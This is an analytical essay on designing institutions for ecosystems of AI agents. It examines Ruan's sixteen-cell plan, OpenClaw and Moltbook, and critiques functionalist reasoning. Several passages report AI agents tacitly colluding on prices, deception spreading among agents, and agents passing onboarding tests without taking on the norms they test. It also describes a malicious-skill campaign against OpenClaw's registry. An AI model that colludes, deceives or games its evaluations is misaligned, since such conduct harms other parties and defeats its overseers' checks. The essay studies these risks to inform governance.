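# Limits of blueprint institutional design for ecosystems of autonomous AI agents

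## Blueprints, institutions and ecosystems of AI agents

Blueprint institutional design means specifying the functions, roles and rules of an institutional system before its members interact, then building to that specification. Some researchers now propose it for AI agents, which are programs built around a large language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes a loop in which an agent plans a step towards its task, acts through its tools, observes the outcome and repeats. As more people let agents act for them online, the agents increasingly deal with one another. The proposals would govern those dealings with a full set of institutions designed in advance, including a constitution, courts, membership rules and certification. Whether that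 can succeed depends on how much a designer can know about agents that have not yet interacted.

### Institutions

The economist Douglass North described institutions as the constraints people devise to shape their dealings with one another. He divided them into formal rules, informal norms, and the means of enforcing both.

The laundry room in a block of flats has formal rules, informal norms and enforcement. A sheet on the door gives each household a two-hour slot, and the lease obliges tenants to respect it. The sheet doesn't cover what to do when a neighbour's wash is still in the machine at the end of a slot, so the tenants have developed their own custom of waiting ten minutes, then taking the clothes out and leaving them folded on the dryer. The landlord can take away a key, but a tenant who keeps overrunning usually just gets a note on the machine and cold looks on the stairs. A newcomer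 who had read only the sheet would not know how the room works. The landlord could have written the sheet before anyone moved in, but the custom could develop only once tenants were sharing the room.

North also distinguished institutions from organisations, as the rules of a game are distinct from the teams. The company that owns the building is an organisation, and the system of slots is an institution. In the sense relevant to AI agents, an institution is a lasting set of rules, roles and means of enforcement that structures how agents, whether people or programs, deal with one another. A marketplace's standing rule that bargains are binding, with a penalty for breaking them, counts as an institution, but a single bargain over a price is too short-lived to count.

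### Blueprint design

An institutional design is a blueprint if its designer specifies the institutions before the members interact, specifies them as a whole so that each part relies on the others, and is not part of the population that will live under them. *Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) is the fullest example for AI agents. It derives an architecture of sixteen institutional cells from the work of the sociologist Talcott Parsons.

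Blueprints are seldom drawn up literally "before the members interact". When Ruan wrote in the spring of 2026, the agents in question had been dealing with one another for months, and Ruan argued that design works best while their social patterns are still simple. The plan is still a blueprint because Ruan takes the list of institutions from a theory of what any society needs, then measures the running population against it. Designers also stand outside the group to varying degrees. Delegates who draft a constitution for their own country will live under it, though most of the people it binds did not help draft it.

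Much rule-making for AI agents is more modest than a blueprint. A platform that caps each agent's spending at fifty dollars a day sets the rule in advance and from outside, but the cap covers a single matter, and the platform can drop it without disturbing anything else. Technical standards are also narrower. Agent2Agent, a protocol that Google announced in April 2025 and later handed to the Linux Foundation, specifies how agents from different makers describe their abilities and exchange messages. It does not specify who may take part, what participants owe one another or who judges a complaint, so two agents can both comply with it while one defrauds the other. Incremental reform, unlike a blueprint, draws on what participants have already done, as when a landlord notices that washes keep overrunning and adds fifteen minutes between laundry slots.

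These distinctions can blur. An identity standard becomes a membership rule once a platform admits only agents with a registered identity. A long series of reforms may also produce a complete system of institutions that nobody specified as a whole.

### Orchestrated systems and open ecosystems

In an orchestrated multi-agent system, one operator assigns every agent its role and place in the workflow. Ruan gives three software frameworks as examples. In CrewAI, the developer names the agents by function (researcher, writer, coder), gives each its tools and sets the order of tasks. In AutoGen, the developer specifies which agents converse with which, and in LangGraph, the workflow is a graph of steps.

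Such a system acts as a single unit, however many agents it has. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) describes a software team in which one agent plans, another executes and another reviews. The agents have different functions, but none has an objective apart from the code they produce together, so the smallest unit that acts independently is the team.

An agent ecosystem is an open population of AI agents with different owners that interact without a central coordinator. Owners can conflict even when they have the same objective. Lee and colleagues give the example of traders in a financial market, who may all aim to maximise their own profit and can each do so at the others' expense. Unlike the planner in a software team, an agent in an ecosystem can keep serving its owner when that harms other agents or defeats the purpose of the platform.

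Many deployments fall between these poles. Reid and colleagues sort them by the minimum governance that any two agents share. At one end, a single organisation governs every agent and can change any of them. In the middle, several organisations bring their agents into a shared environment, such as a marketplace, under rules that they have agreed or that a mediating party has set. At the other end, agents meet unknown counterparties on public infrastructure with no central authority, and have to verify whether they can trust one another or interact without that assurance. The definition of an ecosystem therefore uses "coordinator" in a narrow sense. A website owner who can delete accounts but has no say in what the agents on the site are trying to achieve is not a coordinator in this sense.

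Ruan calls populations of AI agents societies. Lee and colleagues use that word only for populations that live under shared rules, and hold that no AI agent society in this full sense exists yet. "Ecosystem" is the safer term because it does not assume working institutions.

The open kind was still scarce in business in mid-2026. Reid and colleagues consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups, and found that few organisations deliberately connected agents to one another. The main exception was coding tools that start extra worker agents for parts of a task. Customer-facing agents had narrow jobs and strict guardrails. The broad, self-directed agents belonged to consumers, who don't need approval from a compliance department, and these agents had begun to use companies' customer services.

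### OpenClaw and Moltbook

OpenClaw is the best known of the consumer systems. It is free, open-source software that turns a language model into an agent on the user's computer, which the user instructs through a messaging app such as Telegram or WhatsApp. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger published the first version in November 2025. Users extend their agents with "skills", packages of instructions that anyone may publish in a public registry. No central body assigns tasks to the agents. By March 2026, according to Ruan's figures, OpenClaw had more than two million monthly users and the registry had received 10,700 skills. Cochran (2026), in *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it*, calls it the fastest-growing project in the history of GitHub, the site where programmers share code.

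The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum for these agents, on 28 January 2026. Agents post, comment and vote while their human creators watch, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026).

The size of Moltbook's population depends on what one counts. Ruan reports more than 770,000 registered agents in the site's first months, of which about 90,700, or 12 per cent, were active during the period studied. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (Garcia et al., 2026) reports about 185,000 active agents, over 4 million posts and 19 million comments. In June the site's own counter stood at 2.9 million registered agents, some 207,000 of them with a verified human owner. Far fewer people are involved. When the security firm Wiz found the site's database exposed in February, the records listed about 17,000 owners for 1.5 million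 agents, an average of nearly ninety each. Anyone who wanted to give Moltbook's agents a vote would first have to decide whether a person with ninety agents gets ninety votes.

People wrote some of the posts themselves. Reece Rogers, a reporter for *Wired*, posted by hand by copying the commands that agents use. The site then added a puzzle that a language model solves faster than a person can, but a person can have a model solve it. A pattern in Moltbook's data may therefore come partly from the agents, partly from their owners' instructions and partly from people posing as agents.

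Both projects had changed hands or form by late 2026. Meta bought Moltbook in March, and Schlicht and his co-founder Ben Parr joined the company's AI research division, according to Reuters' *Meta acquires AI agent social network Moltbook* (2026). The site is still running. In February, Steinberger had announced that he was joining OpenAI and that his project would pass to a foundation. The foundation, a US non-profit with OpenAI among its major donors, introduced itself in July, when OpenClaw reported 4.5 million new "claws" a week. That figure probably counts downloads, so it is a poor measure of how many agents are running.

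Franzen (2026), in *OpenClaw 2.0 is here, ushering in the era of 'multiplayer' AI coding*, notes that public interest had by then fallen well below its March peak. Version 2.0, released at the end of August, is aimed at teams and companies, with shared sessions, role-based permissions, and administrators who must approve requests for wider privileges. A company that runs OpenClaw this way governs all its agents and can orchestrate them. The same software can therefore fall on either side of the line, depending on who owns the agents and who sets their goals.

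### Emergent behaviour

Emergent behaviour is a population-level pattern that no one specified and that testing agents singly does not reveal. Both conditions are necessary. If the only criterion were that nobody explicitly programmed the behaviour, which is how Ruan describes certain social behaviours, almost everything a language model writes would be emergent, since nobody programs its sentences. The testing condition limits the term to what arises from interaction. If agents are abusive when tested alone, the abuse on a forum full of them is only the sum of their individual faults. Reid and colleagues make much the same distinction when they write of behaviours that "no individual agent's design fully predicts".

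A traffic jam can be emergent under this definition even though jams are familiar. On a crowded motorway with no accident or roadworks ahead, one driver brakes slightly, the driver behind reacts late and brakes a little harder, and some dozens of cars back, somebody stops. No driver wanted a jam and no engineer specified one. Each driver would also pass any test alone on an empty road, so the jam is emergent on both counts. Traffic engineers still expect such jams because they know roughly how dense traffic has to be before they form. They rely on knowledge of how drivers respond to one another, which can only be observed with at least two cars.

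Collusion is a harder case. Suppose a marketplace's designer warns in its founding documents that selling agents might learn to keep prices high together, and the agents then do so. Each agent is instructed only to maximise its owner's profit, and none has sent another a message about prices. They have stopped undercutting each other because it always brought swift retaliation. Lee and colleagues cite market experiments in which language-model agents colluded tacitly and divided markets between them without instructions to do either. The collusion in the example is emergent even though the designer foresaw it. The warning did not build it into the marketplace, since the agents would have colluded anyway, and testing one agent against a fixed list of prices would not have revealed it.

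Small changes to the case would reverse the conclusion. If the owners tell their agents to hold the price at a hundred dollars, someone has specified the pattern. If one of the agents, tested alone, offers to form a cartel with every seller it meets, the test has revealed the danger, and an inspector who approves the agent anyway cannot use emergence as an excuse.

Emergent behaviour, so defined, need not be surprising. If "emergent" meant "unpredictable", blueprints would be unable to anticipate emergent behaviour by definition, and there would be nothing left to investigate. Emergent behaviour need not be harmful either. Garcia found that activity on Moltbook was spread as unevenly as in human online communities, a pattern that nobody designed and that may hurt no one.

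### Predicting, preventing and absorbing

To ask whether a blueprint can cope with emergent behaviour is to ask three things at once, and the answers may differ.

To predict the agents' behaviour, a blueprint's author must state, before the agents interact, which patterns will arise and under what conditions, specifically enough that events could prove the statement wrong. "If sellers can see one another's prices, margins will rise within a month" meets this standard, whereas "Agents may collude" hardly does.

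A designer does not have to predict a harmful outcome to write rules that prevent it. For example, a daily cap on spending limits the damage from frauds that nobody has yet imagined. The designer of the marketplace also found that predicting a harmful outcome does not guarantee that the rules will prevent it.

An ecosystem's institutions can absorb a pattern of behaviour that the blueprint's author did not predict and the rules did not prevent if they can notice it, contain the damage and keep working, using means already in place. Reid and colleagues draw a related distinction between prevention controls, which act on the path from risky conditions to a failure, and recovery controls, which detect a failure under way and limit its consequences. Absorption includes recovery, but it also covers changing the rules afterwards and making room for useful new practices. Prevention and absorption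 can conflict. A rule that forbids every kind of transaction not on an approved list will prevent a great deal of harm, but it will also block any better kind that the agents might have discovered.

Absorption may also be where experience with human institutions transfers worst. Reid and colleagues point out that a failure among agents can spread faster than a person can step in. A court that sits weekly can deal with a dispute between two firms, but not with a cascade that is over in four minutes. Reid and colleagues also point out that many copies of one agent share its flaws and can fail together.

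The separation matters for judging the proposals fairly. Ruan concedes that the sixteen-cell architecture is a design specification and does not predict how agents will behave. Proof that designers cannot foresee what agents will do would therefore not refute the proposal, as long as its rules prevented the worst outcomes or its institutions could absorb them. Conversely, rules that have stopped a known harm give little assurance about an unknown one.

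Absorbing a surprise counts as a success for the blueprint if the original plan included the monitoring, the court and the amendment procedure that dealt with it. If outsiders have to rewrite the rules after each surprise, the population may survive just as well, but its survival is then due to incremental reform.

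## A blueprint for AI agents built from Parsons' four functions

A designer who has to supply every institution in advance needs a way to tell whether anything is missing. For this, Ruan relies on Talcott Parsons, a mid-twentieth-century American sociologist who sought a general account of what holds societies together.

The argument for starting from a theory is that piecemeal rules leave things out. Ruan compared the sixteen-cell plan with five existing frameworks: a standards initiative of the US agency NIST, a risk-management profile from the University of California, Berkeley, Singapore's framework for AI agents, the Council of Europe's AI convention and the EU AI Act. All five address the quality of AI products, but none covers raising capital for an economy of agents or passing on norms to new agents. An ecosystem that adopted all five would therefore still have two empty cells, and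 nothing to connect the other fourteen. These omissions are gaps only if Parsons' list of functions is right. Ruan attributes them to the drafters' view of agents as tools that an organisation deploys within an existing economy.

### Four functions, sixteen institutions

Parsons held that every lasting social system must perform four functions, abbreviated AGIL. Adaptation means obtaining resources from the environment and making them usable, which the economy does in a modern society. Goal attainment means choosing collective aims and mobilising resources to pursue them, which is the work of politics. Integration means coordinating the members and managing their conflicts. Parsons assigned it to the "societal community", which includes shared norms, membership and the courts. Latency, or pattern maintenance, means preserving the society's core values and passing them on, as families, schools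 and churches do. Ruan calls the institutions that serve each function a pillar.

Each pillar is itself a system, so it needs the same four functions. An economy, for example, has to raise capital, produce things, combine existing abilities into new services, and keep its participants committed to common standards. Dividing all four pillars this way gives the sixteen cells in the table.

| Pillar | Obtaining resources | Pursuing goals | Coordinating | Keeping up values |
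|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptation (economy) | Investment and funding | Production and quality control of skills | Innovation and new combinations of skills | Commitment to shared technical standards |
| Goal attainment (politics) | Staff and budgets for governing bodies | Executive: monitoring and incident response | Legislature | Constitution |
| Integration (community) | Forums where members state their interests | Membership and sanctions | Courts | Membership criteria and identity checks |
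| Latency (values) | Certification of safety and trustworthiness | Onboarding of new agents | Oversight of informal norms | Core values and detection of drift from them |

Some of the cells look like duplicates but do different things. The production cell checks whether a skill does what its publisher claims, while the certification cell checks whether it is safe and consistent with the ecosystem's values. A skill that collects strangers' home addresses from the web, and works exactly as claimed, would pass the first check and fail the second. A registry with a single quality mark could not record both results.

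Ruan argues that an ecosystem must develop some institutions in every pillar to last, and that neglecting any pillar leads to predictable failures. Ruan recommends all sixteen as a design, but does not hold that an ecosystem needs them all from the start.

### Values at the top

Parsons also ranked the functions, with values governing norms, norms governing politics, and politics governing the economy. The ranking is a "cybernetic hierarchy", in which parts rich in information direct parts rich in energy. Ruan illustrates it with a thermostat, whose temperature setting uses almost no energy but determines when the furnace burns fuel. In an agent ecosystem, human values should determine which norms the community enforces, those norms should limit political decisions, and political decisions should limit what agents may buy and sell. The lower levels also constrain the higher ones, since a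 rule that today's language models cannot reliably follow is useless even if the value behind it is sound.

An attack on OpenClaw's skill registry illustrates the purpose of the ranking. In January 2026 the security firm Koi.ai found 1,184 malicious skills in the registry, all linked to the same command servers. OpenClaw responded by partnering with VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, and automatically hiding skills after three strikes. The attacker had lost no money and could return with any GitHub account more than a week old. Ruan proposes a four-step response. A values institution classifies the upload as a breach of the ecosystem's commitments. The community revokes the attacker's membership, which is tied to a hard-to-replace identity. Political institutions then amend the constitution so that the same attack fails next time, and the attacker forfeits a deposit.

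Much of the gain would come from the deposit and the lasting identity, which a registry could introduce without any theory of society. Ruan grants that the individual steps are standard practice, but credits the theory with adding that all four pillars must take part and that values must come first. That order is also open to challenge, because the missing identity checks may have been the original failure and the missing values only a contributing one. Ruan accepts that a future crisis that began with a breakdown of enforcement would count against the order.

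A ranking also needs a way to make the lower levels follow the higher ones. Ruan relies on smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain (a public ledger shared among many computers) that carry out their terms automatically. If the constitution forbids a payment, the contract rejects it whether or not the agent agrees. This works for deposits and membership records, but not for decisions about what the ecosystem should value. Ruan classes all four cells of the values pillar as dependent on human judgement outside the blockchain, so control is weakest at the level that should guide all the others.

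The plan also doesn't specify which values to use. The top cell could hold European fundamental rights, American market principles or China's core socialist values, and Ruan considers this neutrality a strength because it makes the plan usable anywhere. But security researchers have found OpenClaw installations in 82 countries, and those agents meet in the same registry and on the same forum. Ruan answers that one constitution can accommodate several sets of requirements, but that leaves its drafters to settle the disagreement.

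### What passes between the pillars

In Parsons' theory, institutions form a society only when something circulates between them. He took money as his model and argued that the other pillars have their own media: power for politics, influence for the community and value-commitment for the values pillar. In Ruan's version for AI agents, money becomes payments in digital tokens, power becomes the authority to issue binding decisions, influence becomes a reputation score, and value-commitment becomes a signed certificate that an agent is aligned with the ecosystem's founding norms.

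Four pillars make six pairs, and each pair has two directions, so there are twelve pathways. Between the economy and politics, for example, transaction fees would pay for the governing bodies, which would in return supply the rules under which agents trade.

Ruan also traces how a fault in one medium could spread. If a certifying body approves nearly every applicant, trading partners soon learn nothing from its certificates. Political decisions that rest on those certificates lose authority, members comply less reliably, and reputation scores lose their meaning. Agents then trade with counterparties whose risk they cannot judge. Counting the institutions would not reveal the problem, since all of them would still exist.

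### Constitution, court and onboarding

The constitution fills the cell for maintaining values within politics. Ruan wants it written in a form that software can interpret. It would cover what agents may do in shared spaces, the rights of the people behind them (including the right to override an agent), a procedure for amendment, and a compulsory review after every governance incident. The core values set out a purpose, and the constitution gives rules for pursuing it. If the value is honesty towards people, for example, the constitution might require an agent to disclose that it is a program whenever it contacts a customer-service desk. The compulsory review is the most relevant part for unforeseen behaviour, because someone must consider after each incident whether the rules should change. However, a harmful pattern that nobody has recognised as an incident would not trigger a review.

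The court hears appeals against sanctions and keeps a register of precedents. Ruan suggests using jurors who put up a deposit, with a human panel for harder cases. If a rival's false complaints led a registry in OpenClaw to hide a harmless train-booking skill, the developer would have no one to appeal to, because Ruan found no appeals body there. The theory also calls for the court to be impartial. A community runs on loyalty and personal ties, so its judges have to set those ties aside to apply its norms consistently. An agent with many well-regarded friends on Moltbook should get the same hearing as one that joined yesterday. Ruan derives a testable hypothesis from this, that sanctioned agents should reoffend less often where courts are impartial.

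The onboarding cell is formally called "kinship and socialization" because Parsons assigned socialization to families. Here the owner takes the parent's place, shaping the agent's habits before release and then staking money on its conduct. Before the agent enters a shared space, the onboarding institution tests its behaviour, records its model, operator and skills, and commits the owner to the constitution. Ruan concedes that an agent may learn to pass the test without acquiring the norms, so monitoring has to continue afterwards.

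The parallel with childhood fails because an owner can replace an agent's language model overnight, and an agent that others have learned to trust may then behave very differently. When a major developer releases a new model, a large share of owners may switch at once. Ruan accepts that if models are replaced faster than agents can be retested, institutional governance gives way to ad hoc enforcement. Compulsory cooling-off periods could slow the replacements, but they would have to be part of the protocols that all agents share, or owners would move to a platform without them.

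### Scoring OpenClaw

Ruan used the plan as a checklist for OpenClaw, drawing on public evidence about more than fifty related projects as of March 2026. Each cell divides into four again, giving 64 yes-or-no questions. The scorers asked whether each cell had infrastructure, had mechanisms in operation, coordinated with other cells, and rested on written values or principles. A yes required a published specification or dedicated infrastructure, a documented case of an event triggering the mechanism, and a purpose specific to governance, which a general-purpose discussion forum would lack.

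The membership and sanctions cell scored two out of four. VirusTotal's scanning and the automatic hiding of suspect skills met the criteria for infrastructure and operation. But neither was formally connected to a court or to economic penalties, and no written principle required sanctions to be proportionate to offences.

| Pillar | Infrastructure | In operation | Coordinated | Written values | Total |
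|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 of 16 |
| Politics | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 of 16 |
| Community | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 of 16 |
| Values | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 of 16 |
| All | 9 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 12 of 64 |

The total of 12 is 19 per cent of the plan. Scoring the doubtful cases strictly gives 11, or 17 per cent, and scoring them generously gives 19, or 30 per cent. The values pillar received its only point because Moltbook gives agents a place to interact. None of the twelve exchange pathways worked; three had begun to form and nine were absent.

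Ruan attributes the pattern to the market. A developer can charge for a payment system, but an institution that monitors values brings in no immediate revenue, so nobody builds one. To show that the gap is general, Ruan also examined the wider set of protocols, wallets, marketplaces and forums that dozens of independent teams have made for agents, and found the same gap. But many of these projects, including the main payment protocol, the wallets and Moltbook, had already served as evidence for the OpenClaw scores, so examining them again adds little confirmation.

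### How firm the score is

Two researchers scored the 64 questions separately, and Ruan reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.82. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The reported value seems inconsistent with the eight initial disagreements that Ruan lists. When only about a fifth of the answers are yes, eight disagreements in 64 give a kappa near 0.65, while a kappa of 0.82 corresponds to about four. A value of 0.65 still indicates fair consistency between the scorers, but it means the scores depend more on interpretation than the published value implies.

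Scoring the legislature took interpretation, even with explicit criteria. In the main text, Ruan gives it 0 out of 4, reasoning that GitHub discussions and forums are general-purpose tools. In the results table, it gets 1 out of 4 because of MoltDAO, a hackathon project with software for submitting proposals and voting on them. The appendix keeps the point while acknowledging that no documented use exists, although the scoring rules require all three criteria to be met. The scorers therefore had to decide for themselves whether an unused voting system is an institution. The point hardly changes the total, but it is a third of the political pillar's score.

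Ruan states that the zero for coordination survives generous scoring, yet two of the points that generous scoring adds are for coordination. One is for the link between VirusTotal and the skill registry, and the other is for the joint handling of security flaws. The zero for exchange pathways depends on what counts as part of the ecosystem. Ruan surveys Virtuals Protocol, a platform through which agents provide services to one another, and describes part of its governance as a working link between economy, politics and community. Counting that link would raise the score above zero. Ruan also presents the 19 per cent as a lower bound in one place and as a maximum in another.

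None of this overturns the broad pattern. On any of these readings, OpenClaw had plenty of payment infrastructure and almost nothing devoted to values.

The score measures how much of the plan exists, not how much harm the existing institutions prevent. VirusTotal's scanning contributes to four of the twelve points, whatever share of malicious skills it catches. Some of the wallets in the survey let owners cap spending and restrict whom an agent may pay. Those limits could stop a theft, but the OpenClaw table counts the wallets only as infrastructure, just as it would count a payment system without limits. To show that coverage protects anyone, a researcher would have to compare the frauds, thefts and breakdowns in ecosystems with high and low scores. Ruan scored one ecosystem and calls the findings illustrative.

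### The limits that Ruan states

The plan is a "design specification", not a "behavioral prediction", so it can allow for agents that evade its institutions. Ruan expects evasion, citing research in which deception spread among competing agents. Making each institution hard to cheat is a large task, which the plan leaves to mechanism design, the branch of economics that devises rules for self-interested players. The plan's first defence against bad behaviour is the norms an agent absorbed before its release, and its second is an owner who bears the cost and corrects the agent. Ruan points out that neither defence helps when the owner is the attacker, as with the 1,184 skills.

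Ruan names evidence that would weaken the case for all sixteen cells. For example, an ecosystem might sustain cooperation and human alignment with fewer than eight cells filled, across at least three pillars, or several independent ecosystems might remain stable without one entire pillar. These are fair tests of whether the institutions are necessary, although Ruan gives no figure for how much cooperation would be enough.

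A separate prediction, which does have figures, is that the politics and values pillars will each score below 25 per cent in at least three out of four ecosystems that grew without a plan. Scores above 50 per cent in both would count against the prediction, though Ruan would treat a single exception as a special case. The prediction concerns which institutions people will build without being told to, so it could come true even in ecosystems that manage well without the missing institutions.

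Ruan also warns that building only part of the plan may be worse than building none of it. Agents could be excluded with no way to contest the decision if there are membership rules but no court, or punished for breaking norms nobody had taught them if there is monitoring but no onboarding. Ruan's own timetable would create the first of these problems, because it sets up the constitution and membership in the first stage but the court only in the third. It also puts the constitution before the core values, although Ruan says the constitution's content depends on them. Building everything at once would avoid both of the timetable's problems, but it would require far more money and agreement at the start.

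The deepest difficulty Ruan acknowledges is that the institutions responsible for values give every other institution its legitimacy, so no legitimate body exists to design them. Ruan suggests wide consultation before launch, founding values that expire unless members ratify them again, a standing procedure for revision, and outside standards bodies. Ruan concedes that none of these fully removes the circularity. Whoever defines what counts as a working institution also gains power over the whole ecosystem. Companies with large stakes in the infrastructure, such as Moltbook's owner Meta, would have strong reason to seek that role.

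### Blueprints based on a separation of powers

A month before the sixteen-cell plan, Ruan (2026) published *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, which proposes a design that starts from the division of authority. An agent has a "logic monopoly" when it plans a task, carries it out and then judges its own work. Ruan would split every task among three branches. Legislation sets the terms, execution does the work within them, and adjudication checks the result before release.

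The design specifies much more than this division. It derives over sixty named institutions from Parsons' scheme and uses eight types of smart contract to enforce their rules. The contracts would run on a blockchain called NetX, with its own token for deposits and penalties. Ruan works at the NetX Foundation and so has a stake in the conclusion that agents need such infrastructure. A design-level case study follows a cross-border financial settlement through the institutions. It can show that the parts are compatible as designed, but it offers no evidence of how agents would behave in these institutions.

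A later version, *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026), leaves part of the rule-making to the agents. It has three tiers of smart contract. People write the foundational contracts, which state the purpose of the economy, the three branches and the hard limits, and no agent can change them. In the current version people also write the procedural contracts, which specify how to legislate, execute and adjudicate. Agents write only the operational contracts, which break a project into tasks and set budgets, deadlines and quality standards. A proposal needs five sponsors, has up to three rounds of debate, and goes to a ranked vote that requires a turnout of at least 60 per cent. Software checks it against the constitution before it takes effect.

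Agents in this scheme plan their own work but cannot change the rules they work under. If the voting procedure or the reputation formula is flawed, they must wait for a panel of human adjudicators to fix it. Ruan and Zhang also point out that the design has no defence if both the adjudicators are compromised and a majority of the working agents are hostile.

The central thesis is that if every agent is accountable to its owner, and most owners are reasonable, the population of agents as a whole should behave as people intend. Tacit collusion is a problem for this thesis, because sellers' agents that keep prices high together serve their owners well, so those owners have no reason to intervene.

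To test the thesis, Ruan and Zhang designed an experiment with preregistered hypotheses. Two hundred agents share a pool of resources for 200 rounds under one of four arrangements: no governance, norms stated only in the agents' instructions, rules enforced by contract, or the full system with economic incentives and simulated human adjudicators. Each arrangement is run ten times, and a second experiment varies the population from 50 to 1,000. Ruan and Zhang make falsifiable predictions: ungoverned agents will complete fewer than 40 per cent of the project's milestones, and agents under the full system more than 80 per cent. If the ungoverned agents exceed 60 per cent, they will conclude that governance was unnecessary.

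Halfway through the experiment, the experimenters add fifteen hostile agents, remove twenty with high reputations and declare a completed milestone a failure. Five of the new agents vote as a bloc by submitting identical rankings, which Ruan and Zhang acknowledge is the easiest kind of coalition to detect. Recovery would show only that the system can handle problems its designers anticipated.

The comparison between stated norms and enforced contracts also has a flaw. Contracts change how strictly the rules bind, but the agents also start making their own rules, so better compliance could come from either change. When Ruan and Zhang described the experiment, they had not yet chosen the main language model, and they left the full trials against hostile agents to a companion paper.

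## Does knowing a society's needs tell us which institutions to build?

Ruan's case for sixteen institutions moves from what a society needs to what a designer should build. Parsons' four functions supply the needs, and Ruan takes them to specify "what institutions a viable agent society must possess". For a single need and a single institution, the inference runs:

1. An agent society can last only if something meets need F.
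2. Institution X meets F.
3. Therefore, an agent society that is to last must have X.

Both premises could be true and the conclusion false, even when the argument sounds like common sense. If F is settling disputes and X is a court, for example, something other than a court might also settle disputes. To make the argument valid, the designer has to add that only X meets F, and then defend that claim as well as the two original premises.

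### Are the needs real?

Sociologists debated these questions in the mid-twentieth century when they argued over functionalism, which explains institutions by the needs they meet for society as a whole. *Manifest and Latent Functions* (Merton, 1957) identified three postulates behind much functionalist work and rejected each of them.

Functional unity is the postulate that a society's established practices benefit the whole society. According to Deflem (2018), Merton objected that this need not be so, especially in large and complex societies. An agent ecosystem is a clear case, since the agents' owners have conflicting aims. When a designer writes that "the society" needs courts, only some of its members need them. A seller who takes payment and delivers nothing is better off without any way to resolve disputes.

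Universal functionalism is the postulate that every institution does something useful. The anthropologist Bronislaw Malinowski held that "every custom, material object, idea and belief fulfils some vital function". Merton considered this unproven and, according to *Sociocultural Systems*, wanted analysts to assess the net balance of an institution's consequences. A blueprint can reflect the same postulate, even though its designer has no duty to defend existing customs. Ruan's table of the sixteen institutions lists the problems each would solve but has no column for the problems each might cause.

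Indispensability is the postulate that a society could not do without the institutions it has. Quality Research International's *Social Research Glossary* notes that Merton found two assumptions in it, that every society must perform certain functions and that only certain institutions can perform them. Someone can accept the first and reject the second, as Merton did in what he called a major theorem: "so may the same function be diversely fulfilled by alternative items".

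Even the claim that certain functions are necessary is hard to test until someone defines what it means for a society to last. An animal without oxygen dies, but a marketplace that loses half its traders and keeps the rest for ten years has lasted by some standards and not by others. The list of functions also depends on the theory. Ruan acknowledges that other sociological theories, such as those of Niklas Luhmann and Anthony Giddens, would lead to different architectures, and prefers Parsons partly because the four-by-four grid gives a finer checklist. But any four headings can be divided into four parts each, so the grid's detail is not evidence that a society needs every function in it.

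### Does the institution do what it is for?

It is easy to accept that an institution X meets a need F when F defines X, as settling disputes defines a court. Merton's distinction between manifest and latent functions shows why knowing that purpose isn't enough. Manifest functions are consequences that help a group or its members adapt and that they intend. Latent functions are consequences that also help, but that nobody intends or recognises.

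Merton's example is the rain ceremonies of the Hopi, a Native American people. The ceremonies do not produce rain, but they bring the group's scattered members together for a common activity, which may strengthen their sense of belonging. An observer who looks only at the ceremonies' stated purpose will attribute them to superstition and be unable to explain why they continue.

The example should trouble designers because it shows that an institution can survive without succeeding. Suppose a marketplace sets up a court and sellers ignore its judgments. The court might still run for years because angry buyers like having somewhere to complain. A count of the marketplace's institutions would include the court, even though no buyer had recovered any money through it.

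Latent effects also make alternatives harder to compare. Merton gives the example of a new wage system. An employer might judge it by whether fewer workers leave, but a sociologist would also ask how it affects the workers' trade union. Two wage systems could reduce departures equally and have opposite effects on the union, so they would be equivalent only to someone who had already decided that the union didn't matter.

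### From one institution to a class of them

The philosopher Carl Hempel examined the logic of such arguments in 1959. Cummins, in *Functional Analysis*, sets out Hempel's version in four steps: (1) a system functions adequately in a certain setting; (2) it can do so only if a certain condition holds; (3) if the system had a particular trait, the condition would hold; (4) therefore, the system has that trait.

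The last step does not follow, as Cummins notes, because a different trait might satisfy the same condition. A city whose residents have enough to drink must have a water supply, but not necessarily a reservoir, since it might use wells or a desalination plant.

There are two ways to repair the argument. One is to claim that only this trait would satisfy the condition, but that brings back indispensability, which can seldom be shown. The other is to conclude only that the system has at least one of the traits that would satisfy the condition, which Hempel thought the evidence could usually support. Sociologists call these traits functional equivalents, meaning different arrangements that meet the same need. This weaker conclusion is sound, but it is not very informative unless someone can list the traits.

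A designer can infer even less than Hempel's analyst, who observes a functioning system and can conclude that something is meeting the need. The designer has no functioning system to observe, and can conclude only that the ecosystem, if it is to function, will need one of the institutions that could meet the need. To choose one, the designer must know what resources each would use, what else it would do and whether it would work on these agents. The designer can't work out any of this from the need alone.

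### Elster, Cohen and the feedback loop

While Hempel's point concerns which institution a need supports, the political theorist Jon Elster questioned whether a need can explain any institution at all. He criticised what he called Merton's principle. AcaWiki's *Functional Explanation* summarises this as the principle that when an institution has beneficial consequences that nobody intended or recognised, those consequences explain it.

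Elster thought that far more was necessary. For the benefit Y to explain institution X in group Z, five conditions must hold:

1. Y is an effect of X.
2. Y benefits Z.
3. The people who produce X do not intend Y.
4. The members of Z do not recognise Y, or do not recognise that X causes it.
5. Y keeps X in existence through a causal feedback loop that passes through Z.

An example from the philosopher G. A. Cohen shows how all five could hold. In some industry, larger factories would be cheaper to run, but no manager knows this. A few firms build large factories anyway, for prestige. Their costs fall, they undercut their rivals, and the small factories close. Through this feedback loop of competition, large factories come to dominate because they are cheaper to run, although nobody built them for that reason.

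Functionalists usually showed that an institution was beneficial and stopped there. In his essay for *Analytical Marxism* (Roemer, 1986), Elster calls this naive functionalism and objects that the benefit may be an accident or may share a cause with the institution. His example, from the historian Paul Veyne, is that subjects in the ancient world tended to resign themselves to being ruled, which suited their rulers. On Veyne's account, severe inequality produced both the resignation and its usefulness, and the rulers could have kept power by force without it. The usefulness therefore does not explain why the subjects were resigned.

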